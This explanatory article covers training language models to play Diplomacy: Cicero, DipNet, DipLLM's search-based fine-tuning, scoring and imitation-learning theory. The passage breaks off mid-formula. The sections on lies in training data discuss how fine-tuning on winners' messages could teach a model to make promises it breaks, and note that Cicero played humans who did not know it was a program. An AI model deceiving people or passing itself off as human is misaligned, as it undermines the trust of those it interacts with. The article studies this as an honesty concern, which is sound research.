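# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of general language models for the game of Diplomacy

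## What is Diplomacy, and what did Cicero achieve in it?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding one of the powers of early twentieth-century Europe: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. It has no dice or cards. Before each turn the players talk in private, two at a time, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Hardly anyone gets far without help from other players, who also want to win. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s, and until about 2020 good human players beat their programs easily.

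The full game, including conversation, was the last form of Diplomacy that AI learned to play well. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a system from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, that could do this. Cicero contains about twenty neural networks, and training it took hundreds of processors. Other groups have since tried the cheaper approach of taking a general language model, a network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and training it further on Diplomacy. Two questions are how close this gets to Cicero and what happens to a model's honesty when its training rewards success in a game where lying is legal and common.

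### The rules

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. The game starts in the year 1901. Each year has a spring and a fall turn, when units move, and a winter turn, when players with more centers than units may build units and players with fewer must disband the excess. A player who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. This is hard because the other players tend to gang up on the leader, and about 60% of the human games collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) ended in a draw.

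On a movement turn, each unit gets one order. It can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet) convoy an army across water. Only one unit fits in a province and all units are equally strong, so an army can't dislodge another unsupported army without support. A supporting unit stays where it is and adds its strength to another unit's attack or defense, provided it could itself have moved to the province in dispute. Units can support those of other players, and most of the bargaining in the game is about such support.

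Suppose a German army is in Burgundy and France wants to drive it out. France has an army next door in Paris, but one army attacking another of equal strength results in a standoff. England has an army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, and promises to support the attack. If England keeps its promise, France attacks with a strength of two against one, takes the province, and forces the German army to retreat. If England instead moves its army into Picardy, an empty province beside Paris, the French attack has a strength of only one and fails, and France now has an English army next to Paris as well as the German army in Burgundy. France finds out only when everyone reveals their orders, too late to change its own.

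All agreements are non-binding (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*), so the rules give France no remedy when England breaks one. The only penalty for England is that France will remember the broken agreement.

Support can also fail without a betrayal. An attack on the supporting unit cuts its support, so a second German army attacking Belgium from the Ruhr would have saved Burgundy even if England had been loyal. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, where an Italian attack on Marseilles cuts a French support and keeps France out of Burgundy. France can tell a cut support from a betrayal because the orders become public. But honesty is hard to measure in this game, because France can't tell whether England was lying when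 it made the promise or got a better offer from Germany afterwards.

### Playing with and without messages

The game as described, with free private messages, is full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players send no messages and see only each other's orders, but they can still communicate a little through those orders. An unrequested support order for a neighbor's army is a fairly clear offer of alliance, and stationing fleets off someone's coast is a fairly clear threat. Most AI work before Cicero used the no-press game because it removes the problem of language.

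Without messages, players also coordinate less effectively. Paquette and colleagues found that the share of human players' support orders that went to another player's units was nearly the same in no-press games (14.7%) as in games with private messages (14.4%). But only 7.7% of those supports were decisive in no-press games, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without them, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages. A good no-press result is therefore evidence that a program gives good orders, but it leaves open whether the program could get other players to coordinate their orders with its own.

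### Scoring

Since so many games end without a winner, researchers need a way to score a draw. The usual one is the sum-of-squares (SoS) score, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, define as follows, with C standing for a player's number of centers:

score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Suppose a game stops with the players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers. The squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. Squaring favors players who are ahead, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42.0%, with only 29% of the centers. The player on five centers has slightly more than an equal share of the board (34/7, or about 4.9) but scores only 25/238, or 10.5%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or about 14.3%, which is the baseline for comparison. SearchBot, a no-press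 program by Gray and colleagues, averaged 26.6% over 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, which put it in the top 2% of players there.

Games against people are slow to arrange, so most comparisons use the 1v6 test, in which one program plays one power and copies of another program play the other six. If the first program averages more than 14.3%, or one seventh of the total score, it does better than the copies. Running the test both ways is useful because a program can do well when it plays one power and badly when it plays six, or the reverse.

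### Too many moves to list

A player's move consists of one order for each of their units, so the number of possible moves multiplies with every added unit. Paquette and colleagues give a maximum of 34 units with an average of 26 possible orders each, and later papers repeat the figure. Thirty-four units is too high for real play, since the game ends when someone gets 18 centers. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, put the maximum at 17. At 26 orders each, three units have 17,576 possible combinations, ten have about 1.4 × 10^14, and seventeen have about 10^24, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves for a chess player.

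No program can score every entry in a list that long, and any set of training games covers only a tiny fraction of it. Picking orders at random also fails, because they only work in combination. For example, a unit wastes its turn if it supports a move that the other unit doesn't make. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues show a position in which France is doing well, but exactly two sets of Austrian orders would drive out a French unit. Random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries.

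A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it could in principle write out all its orders in one go, without choosing from a list. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In 1v6 games against DipNet, the program of Paquette and colleagues, the model scored 0.2% when it named all its orders at once, and further training on Diplomacy raised that only to 0.8%. When it chose for one unit at a time, with its earlier choices in view, training raised its score from 9.9% to 29.4%. Some of the improvement from choosing one unit at a time may come from the prompts, which each included a short list of candidate orders for that unit. Such a list is impossible for a full set of combinations.

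### The vocabulary of training

A *policy* gives the probability that a player chooses each possible action in a given position. Probabilities matter because players move simultaneously. If France always attacks Burgundy in some position, Germany will always be ready, so a good policy assigns some probability to several different moves.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs. In Diplomacy, an example might be a position and the orders a human player gave in it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make those orders more likely. The model learns to imitate bad play as well as good, and the training does not reward winning.

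*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model without example answers. The model acts and receives a number as a reward, such as its final score, and training makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. This can make a model better than the people it first learned from. It is also inefficient, because one score at the end of a long game is the only feedback on hundreds of separate orders.

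*Self-play* provides opponents for RL by putting copies of the same model in all or most of the seats. In two-player games such as chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods are guaranteed to reach unbeatable play given enough computing power. This guarantee doesn't hold when players need each other's cooperation.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves these grids unchanged and trains a small correction to each, stored as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while the two thin grids typically have about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. Xu and colleagues trained DipLLM this way.

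*KL divergence* measures how much one policy differs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy τ, it is the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). If people in some position attack half the time and hold half the time, a program that attacks 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, about 0.37. A program that always plays an order people choose 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. Researchers often subtract some multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that unusual play is worthwhile only if it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. When the reference is a model of human play, they call it an anchor policy.

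### How Cicero works

Cicero has a part that plans its actions, a part that writes messages but does not choose the plan, and filters that throw out bad messages. The writing part is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained first on general internet text and then, by supervised fine-tuning, on messages from about 40,000 human games.

The planner does this. A separate model, trained to imitate people, uses the board and the conversation so far to propose plausible actions for every player. The planner keeps only 35 per player, so Cicero doesn't have to search all 10^24 possibilities. It then takes the other players one at a time and runs an equilibrium search, which repeatedly adjusts Cicero's policy and the other player's in response to each other. Actions with a better expected score gain weight, and a KL penalty keeps the policies close to human-like play. The expected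 scores come from another network that learned by self-play, without any messages. Finally, the planner picks the action for Cicero that does best against its predictions of the other players' actions, with a slight preference for actions that fit Cicero's messages.

The planner gives the writer an *intent*, which consists of the action Cicero currently plans to play and a desired action for the other player, chosen from those that player might plausibly take anyway. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the writer may produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The planner updates the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays its latest planned action at the end of the turn. Its messages are based on its planned actions partly to make it more honest.

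The intents improved the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues had experts judge messages in 126 positions. Given only the conversation, the language model wrote messages that fitted the agent's plan 76% of the time, and the experts rated 21% as high quality. When the model was also given the board and the intent, those figures rose to 93% and 37%.

Even so, a lot of what the model wrote was unusable. Sixteen classifiers filter out nonsense. They were trained to tell real human messages from deliberately damaged ones, for example with one province name swapped for another. Further checks remove messages that contradict the intent or would give away too much. Brown and colleagues set the classifiers to be strict. On a sample where experts had marked about a quarter of the messages as nonsense, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages. In live games they rejected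 53% of what the model wrote. Cicero could discard this many because it could always generate another message. A language model playing on its own has no such filters unless someone adds them.

### Cicero against people

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Its accounts looked human, and the other players did not know they faced a program. The games were fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and stopped after the game year 1908. Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

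Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as more than double the human average, which is true but slightly overstates how well Cicero did. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so if Cicero takes 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Forty games is also a small sample. SearchBot's average over 116 games had a standard error of 3.2 points, and the same spread over 40 games would give about 5.5. Cicero would still be about two standard errors above average, and its shorter games probably varied less. It seems fair to call Cicero a strong player by human standards, but not better than the best humans, which Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim. They also note that longer negotiation periods might be harder for Cicero, since people then discuss plans in more detail.

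Conversation changed what Cicero did on the board, but human players were better at using it. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted supports between Cicero and other players for moves that the supported player actually made. Cicero's orders before any messages would have produced 2.1 of these per game, and the orders it gave produced 2.6. The human players in the same games had 3.5.

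The 1v6 tests are harder to interpret, because a high score in the full-press game may show only that the other six players are gullible. Against six programs that simply imitate human play and conversation, Cicero scored 32.0%, while a single imitator among six Ciceros scored 4.5%. Cicero's score fell to 13.7% when it sent no messages, but good negotiation may not explain the difference, since switching off the nonsense filters raised the score to 35.8%, and letting Cicero send about four times as many messages raised it to 50.4%. The imitators had learned from human games that players who send many friendly messages tend to act friendly, so they cooperated with anyone who messaged them a lot. Sending that many messages to six Ciceros brought a score of only 15.7%, barely above average.

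### Where the language model sits

Cicero is a special-purpose system, but it contains a fine-tuned language model and could not have negotiated without one. Other networks make a plan, the language model writes messages about it, and still more networks check those messages. A later approach, which needs fewer resources, gives the language model more to do. One general model reads the position and chooses the orders, and in full-press games it also negotiates. DipLLM attempts only to choose orders, in no-press games. Without a planner running during the game, training has to build whatever the planner contributed into the model's own parameters.

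## What does a language model learn from records of human games?

The cheapest training material for Diplomacy is the record of games that people have already played. A model can learn two things from it: which orders people give in a position, and which messages they send. The training works the same way for both. For a situation x and a human answer consisting of the pieces y₁ to yₙ, with p standing for the probabilities that the model assigns, it minimizes

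loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

A piece of text adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. The formula doesn't include who won the game or whether a message was true.

### Copying orders

DipNet, the no-press program of Paquette and colleagues, was the first to learn the game from a large collection of human play. It is a network built for the Diplomacy board, with no general knowledge of language. Of the 156,468 games in the collection, only 33,279 were no-press, while 105,266 had private messages, which the collection did not include. So in two thirds of the games, DipNet learned from players' orders without the conversations in which they may have agreed on them.

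DipNet's input gives each province's owner and unit, along with every player's orders from the previous movement turn, coded to show who helped whom against whom. Sixteen layers pass this information between neighboring provinces. The network then picks an order for each of the player's units from a list of legal ones. It handles one unit at a time, roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right, and takes its earlier picks into account.

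On games held back from training, DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it was given the human's actual orders for the preceding units, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own earlier predictions. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. No model could reach 100%, since different people play the same position differently. A version given only the lists of legal orders, with no information about the board, still predicted 47.8% of individual orders, so much of human play seems to be routine. The board matters more for complete sets of orders, of which that version predicted 14.7% correctly.

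Paquette and colleagues also had the network write each order in pieces ("army", "Paris", "hold"), as a language model does. This was slightly worse, at 60.3%, and 58.4% with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

DipNet played clearly better than earlier hand-written programs. One DipNet against six copies of Albert, the strongest of those programs, won 28.9% of games outright, while one Albert against six DipNets won 5.8%. DipNet was weaker at cooperation. When copies of it played each other, 7.4% of their support orders went to another player's units, about half the human rate. I suspect this is partly because DipNet had no access to the players' messages, and support orders arranged in private are hard to predict from the board alone.

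*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work that added an equilibrium search to an imitation policy, with a KL penalty for departing from that policy. The combination predicted human moves at least as well as imitation alone and played much better. Search can help with prediction as well as play because a pure imitator makes some blunders that the people it copies would avoid, and search removes some of these.

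### Copying messages

Cicero's message writer learned from the 40,408 webDiplomacy games that included conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues had 12,901,662 messages from these games, about 319 per game, and used all but 20,563 of them for training. Each message was one training example. The model had to predict it, piece by piece, from a text containing:

- the sender's conversations with all six other players up to that moment
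- the current position and the earlier orders
- the game's settings, such as the length of a turn and the scoring system
- the time since the last message
- the sender's rating, from 1 to 5
- an intent, meaning the orders that the message implied for sender and recipient

The rating is a simple way to make better use of data from players of mixed skill. The model learned during training how messages from strong and weak players differ, and Bakhtin and colleagues always set the rating to 5 during play so that it imitated roughly the top 20% of players.

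Adding the board and the intent to the model's input improved its messages much more than its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity fell only 4%, from 8.02 for a model with only the conversation to 7.70 for the full version. But when Bakhtin and colleagues had experts read the messages, the share consistent with the position rose from 62% to 87%. Most words in a message are easy to guess from the conversation, but the few that depend on the board, such as the name of a province, determine whether the message makes sense. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model negotiates well.

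The message-writing model also learned to chat about time zones, internet connections and previous games, as people do, although none of this applied to it. Bakhtin and colleagues blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop such messages. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a model that matched the average would have missed chances to coordinate. The team therefore added rules that made Cicero write more.

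### Fine-tuning on successful players

If good players negotiate differently, training a general language model only on their messages might help. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They sorted messages by eight tactics, several of which can appear in the same message: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologizing, voicing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

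Li and colleagues used a language model to label 4,000 games because labeling them by hand would take too long. They first compared three small models with three experts, all co-authors of the paper, on 128 messages. Qwen3-8B with detailed instructions and examples did best. On average, the models agreed moderately with the experts, and more than paid crowd workers did. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments and low for personal thoughts. But apologies and compliments are rare, so in a sample of 128, most of that agreement must come from both sides answering "no". The check therefore gives limited evidence that the labeling model finds the apologies that exist.

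Li and colleagues then compared each player's tactics with the number of supply centers the player gained or lost that year. All eight tactics correlated positively with gains. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. A classifier that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centers was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a trivial guess.

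The researchers kept 18,420 turns of dialogue from phases in which the player gained centers and used them to fine-tune three models with LoRA. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Each run took about a day on four graphics processors. The training template contains a short instruction, the message received and the human's reply. It leaves out the board and the orders, which Cicero's writer did receive.

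To measure the effect, Li and colleagues gave the models 1,000 situations from human games and had each write one reply. They counted how often each tactic occurred per sentence, which gives a list of eight numbers for the model, m, and another for the humans, h. One of their measures of the difference is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (m · h) / (|m| |h|)

The distance between a model's and humans' use of tactics is 0 if they use the tactics in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tactic in common. Fine-tuning reduced this distance by 2.2% for the R1-based model, which started farthest from the humans, and by 0.7% for Magistral, which started closest.

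These changes are small, at 0.022 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only two tactics, and humans discussed moves at a rate of 0.6 per sentence and built rapport at a rate of 0.3. A model that did both at a rate of 0.6 would have a distance of 0.051. Cutting its rapport rate to 0.5 would reduce the distance to 0.027, a bigger improvement than the larger of the two that Li and colleagues report. Word choice also changed little. The largest shift in any category was 0.017, where Llama and the humans differed by more than 0.12, and in some categories training moved the models away from human usage.

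The measure also doesn't test whether a message makes sense, so a reply can count as discussing moves even if the move is impossible. In one published example, the fine-tuned R1-based model offers to move an army from Belgium to Moscow. Moscow is at the other end of the map and has no coast, so the army couldn't get there in one turn even by convoy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of their fine-tuned models played a game. Their experiment therefore shows a slight change in style, but not whether the models became better at Diplomacy.

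### Do the tactics cause the gains?

There is also reason to doubt that the style was worth copying. People who write more will use more of every tactic, and strong players write more. Li and colleagues ran a second analysis that included the length of the messages, and most of the positive results disappeared:

| Tactic | Correlation with centers gained | Coefficient with message length included |
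|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Voicing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The columns use different units, so only the signs are comparable. The second analysis also lets the effect of each tactic vary with length, which makes single coefficients hard to interpret. Still, only two of the eight tactics keep a clear positive association. Li and colleagues conclude that logic and credibility work better than appeals to emotion. This doesn't fit their results well, because giving reasons has a negative association, while building rapport, which they class as emotional, has a strongly positive one.

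Even the two remaining correlates of success may not cause it. A player whose attack is going well has more moves to discuss and more people who want to be friends. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centers. At five centers, winners used about 20 tactics a year by the paper's adjusted count, while losers used 12.5. Winners therefore don't talk more only because they hold more of the board. But they may be better players who also talk more, and a model that copies their talk doesn't acquire their skill.

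Cicero's designers had the same problem, which also explains why a flood of messages could persuade the imitators in their tests. Cicero's filter for strategically bad messages therefore assumes that a message can affect the game only by changing what the recipient is likely to do, and uses search to estimate that change. Bakhtin and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem of causation. For a fine-tuned model, the direct test would be to compare its scores over many games with and without the training.

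### Can an imitator beat the people it copies?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that standard training would teach their model to imitate the human messages but not to outperform them. This is nearly right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of it. If k players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator's policy is the average of theirs:

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

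Its expected reward is then the average of their rewards, and an average can't be higher than the best player's result.

The proof assumes that the model picks each action as often as players chose it in the training data. This changes with a setting called temperature. When it is near zero, the model always picks the most probable action. Suppose three players each find the best order half the time and otherwise make a mistake, and each player makes a different mistake. A model that imitates all three equally gives the best order a probability of 50% and each mistake about 17%. At normal temperature, it picks the best order half the time, as the players do. Near zero, it always picks the best order, because that is the most common choice across the three players. But if all three make the same mistake 60% of the time, the model always makes that mistake at a temperature near zero.

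Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at very low temperature. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than the players in its data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. A small language model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, the model can do better than them only if they write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts that no single expert knows all of.

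Imitation can remove blunders that players make independently, which are surely common in Diplomacy, but not a bad habit that most players share. Low temperature also has a drawback in Diplomacy that it lacks in chess, because players move simultaneously and a low temperature makes the model's moves easy to predict.

### Lies in the data

A vote among players doesn't remove lies either, because lies often help the liar and many players tell the same ones, while blunders hurt the player who makes them and vary from person to person. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely state hostile plans honestly, so the most probable message from someone about to attack may well be a friendly one. A model sampled at low temperature would then send that message more reliably than people do.

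Selecting successful players could make this worse. A player who promises to stay out of Belgium and then takes it gains a center, so the filter Li and colleagues used would keep the promise as an example of effective negotiation. They did not measure how often this happened.

Cicero's training dealt with lies by changing their labels. People don't record their plans, so a separate model inferred the intent behind each of the 12.9 million messages. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this model on turns that looked honest. They estimated how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The model then predicted what the players would do if both meant what they had said. In the earlier example where England promises to support France into Burgundy but moves to Picardy, the promise gets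 the label "support France into Burgundy". The message stays in the data, but the model that writes messages learns to send it when England does plan to give that support.

On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Whether the trained model's messages are truthful then depends on the intent it receives from the planner. A general model fine-tuned on messages alone has no intent in its input, so its training does not connect the promises in its messages with the orders it will give.

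## How did DipLLM learn from equilibrium search?

DipLLM learned from the results of an equilibrium search instead of from human games. Xu and colleagues ran the search on positions from no-press games and trained a general language model to give the orders that the search favored. The search is slow, but they needed it only to prepare the training data.

### The search

The search algorithm has the name piKL-Hedge. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it from Hedge, an older method of computing equilibria, by adding a KL penalty for departing from human-like play. For a single turn, it works as follows:

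1. A policy network proposes candidate actions for each player. An action here means a complete set of orders, one for each of the player's units.
2. Every player has a policy over their own candidates, and the search draws one action from each policy.
3. For each candidate of each player, the search works out what would happen if the other six played the actions just drawn. A value network then estimates the player's final score from the resulting position.
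4. The search averages these estimates over all rounds so far, shifts probability toward candidates with a high average, and returns to step 2.

Xu and colleagues ran 256 rounds with up to 50 candidates per player. One turn can therefore take 7 × 50 × 256 = 89,600 estimates, so a model that plays equally well without searching would save a lot of computation. They write the policy that comes out of the search as

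π(a) ∝ exp(β log τ(a) + Q(a))

- π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a.
- τ(a) is the probability of a under the anchor policy. Here the anchor is DipNet, the program that imitates human orders.
- Q(a) is the expected score of a, given the other players' policies.
- β sets how much the anchor counts relative to the score. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total.

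The exponential gives better actions more probability without reducing any candidate to zero. The policy therefore stays mixed.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. At λ = 0.1, the search scored about 1.4 times as much as a pure imitator in games against six imitators. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than a search with no penalty.

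### A missing division

The formula that Xu and colleagues give differs from the original. In the notation of *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the original is

π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

Here λ has the role of β, and κ is a number that shrinks from round to round. If scores lie between 0 and 1, κ is below 0.01 by round 256. With λ at 0.1, dividing by κ + λ then makes the exponent nine or ten times as large. The two formulas agree only if κ + λ equals 1.

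Leaving out the division changes the policy a lot. Suppose there are only two actions. One has an expected score of 0.20 and people choose it 50% of the time, while the other has an expected score of 0.30 and people choose it 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1 and κ near zero, the original formula gives the rare action about 5% of the probability. Without the division, the rare action gets 43%. The version in *DipLLM* therefore gives the two actions similar probabilities, even though people strongly prefer the first and the second scores much better.

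Xu and colleagues took most of their search settings from the original implementation, so their search probably included the division. But they derive the training target from the formula without the division, which affects several later steps.

### From the board to a prompt

The training data came from games that DipNet played. piKL-Hedge estimated the value of the candidate actions for positions in these games. It used a value network from earlier reinforcement learning, so DipLLM indirectly benefits from training that other researchers had already done.

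A program then turned each position into text. One published example puts the model in charge of Turkey in spring 1905. The prompt lists every player's armies, fleets and supply centers, the empty provinces, and the orders everyone gave on the previous turn. It also lists the orders already chosen for three Turkish units:

- the army in Bulgaria supports the fleet in the Ionian Sea in moving to Greece
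- the fleet in the Aegean Sea supports the same move
- the fleet in the Black Sea supports the army in Bulgaria

The prompt then lists six candidate orders for the fleet in the Ionian Sea and ends where the model must name the best one. Two units are already supporting an attack on Greece, so the fleet should make that attack. If it went to Naples instead, both supports would be wasted. A model that chose each unit's order independently would often make this mistake.

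The six candidates leave out some legal orders, such as having the fleet hold or move to Albania. An earlier step has therefore narrowed the choice, and the list probably comes from DipNet. DipLLM only has to pick from a handful of reasonable orders.

Each unit's order became a separate training example. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these examples with LoRA, going through the data five times. In one experiment they varied the amount of data, and the largest set came from 500 games.

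DipNet's role in this pipeline limits what DipLLM can learn. DipNet played the games, so the training data contains positions that DipNet tends to reach, and a stronger player will often reach others. If DipNet also proposed the candidate moves, as the anchor policy did in the original method, then the data lacks good moves that DipNet never proposed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DipLLM depends on other models' data and suggest that it could generate its own through self-play.

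### Splitting one decision into several

The search assigns values to complete actions, but DipLLM chooses one order at a time. Xu and colleagues therefore needed targets for individual orders that would combine into the right policy for the whole action.

Write f(a) for the exponent β log τ(a) + Q(a), which I will call the joint score of an action. The joint policy is then exp(f(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(f) over all possible actions. Suppose a player has D units and has chosen orders a₁ to a_d for the first d of them. The unit-level value of these choices is

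V_d(a₁, …, a_d) = log Σ exp(f(a₁, …, a_D))

where the sum runs over all possible orders for the remaining units. An order is therefore valuable if it leaves good options for the units that come after it. For the last unit nothing remains to sum over, and V_D is just f.

The probability of an order, given the earlier ones, is

p(a_d | a₁, …, a_{d−1}) = exp(V_d) / Σ exp(V_d)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the alternatives for unit d. Since exp(V_d) is already a sum over the orders of all later units, adding it up over unit d's orders gives exp(V_{d−1}). For the first unit, the denominator is Z. With three units, the probability of the whole action is

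[exp(V₁) / Z] × [exp(V₂) / exp(V₁)] × [exp(V₃) / exp(V₂)] = exp(V₃) / Z = exp(f(a₁, a₂, a₃)) / Z

The middle terms cancel, leaving the joint policy. This result, the first theorem in *DipLLM*, is the ordinary chain rule of probability, and it holds for any joint policy and any sequence of units. DipNet also chooses orders one unit at a time, so the new part is the target that Xu and colleagues assign to each choice.

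The theorem shows that choosing orders one unit at a time loses nothing in principle. This approach also leaves far fewer options to compare, only 260 for a player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each. But the theorem doesn't show that a language model can learn the target well.

### An example with two armies

Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and Germany has an army in Burgundy, which borders both. Paris can attack Burgundy or hold, and Marseilles can support that attack or hold. A supported attack gets a joint score of 1.0. An unsupported attack fails and provokes Germany, so it gets 0.0. If Paris holds, the score is 0.5 whatever Marseilles does.

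| Paris | Marseilles | Joint score f | exp(f) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Supports | 1.0 | 2.72 | 38.7% |
| Attacks | Holds | 0.0 | 1.00 | 14.3% |
| Holds | Supports | 0.5 | 1.65 | 23.5% |
| Holds | Holds | 0.5 | 1.65 | 23.5% |

Paris chooses first. The unit-level value of attacking is log(2.72 + 1.00) = 1.31, and that of holding is log(1.65 + 1.65) = 1.19. Paris therefore attacks 53% of the time and holds 47%. If Paris attacks, Marseilles supports it 2.72/3.72, or 73%, of the time. Multiplying 53% by 73% gives 39%, as in the table.

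If France chose its order for Marseilles with the same overall frequencies but independently of its order for Paris, it would make an unsupported attack 20% of the time instead of 14%.

### The shortcut

Computing V₁ exactly means summing over every combination of orders for the later units, and the method was meant to avoid handling that enormous number of combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a lower bound. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest exponent, so they use the joint score of a single complete action as the value of every order in it.

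In the example, attacking then gets the score of its best continuation, 1.0, and holding gets 0.5. Paris now attacks 62% of the time instead of 53%, and otherwise holds. If Marseilles still chooses as before, the probability of a supported attack rises from 39% to 46%, and that of an unsupported attack, the worst combination, rises from 14% to 17%.

The shortcut goes wrong because it ignores how many good continuations an order has. Holding works well with both of Marseilles's orders, while attacking works with only one. Unlike the exact sum, the lower bound gives holding no credit for this. As a result, the shortcut favors orders that work only if the other units do exactly the right thing.

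Xu and colleagues mistakenly call the bound tight and say that the best joint action attains it exactly. The best continuation of Paris's attack has a score of 1.0, but the exact value is 1.31. The two would be equal only if there were a single continuation.

The size of the error depends on the missing division. Dividing the scores by 0.1 first, as the original formula does when κ is near zero, makes them 10, 0, 5 and 5. Paris then attacks 98.7% of the time by the exact sum and 99.3% by the shortcut, so the error nearly disappears. When the differences between scores are large, the best continuation makes up most of the sum.

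The shortcut also seems avoidable. The search covers at most 50 complete actions per player, and summing 50 exponentials takes almost no time, so Xu and colleagues could have computed the sum exactly over the actions they had values for.

### The loss

To train the model, Xu and colleagues minimize the KL divergence of the target policy from the model's policy. Writing π* for the target and p for the model, this divergence is

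Σ π*(a) log π*(a) − Σ π*(a) log p(a)

Training can't change the first sum, because it contains only the target. So training should maximize the second sum, Σ π*(a) log p(a). One straightforward way is to draw orders from the target policy and train on them with equal weights, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another is to include every candidate order once and weight each by its target probability.

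The loss in *DipLLM* resembles the weighted version. It maximizes the average, over the training data, of

exp(V_d) × log p(a_d | position, a₁, …, a_{d−1})

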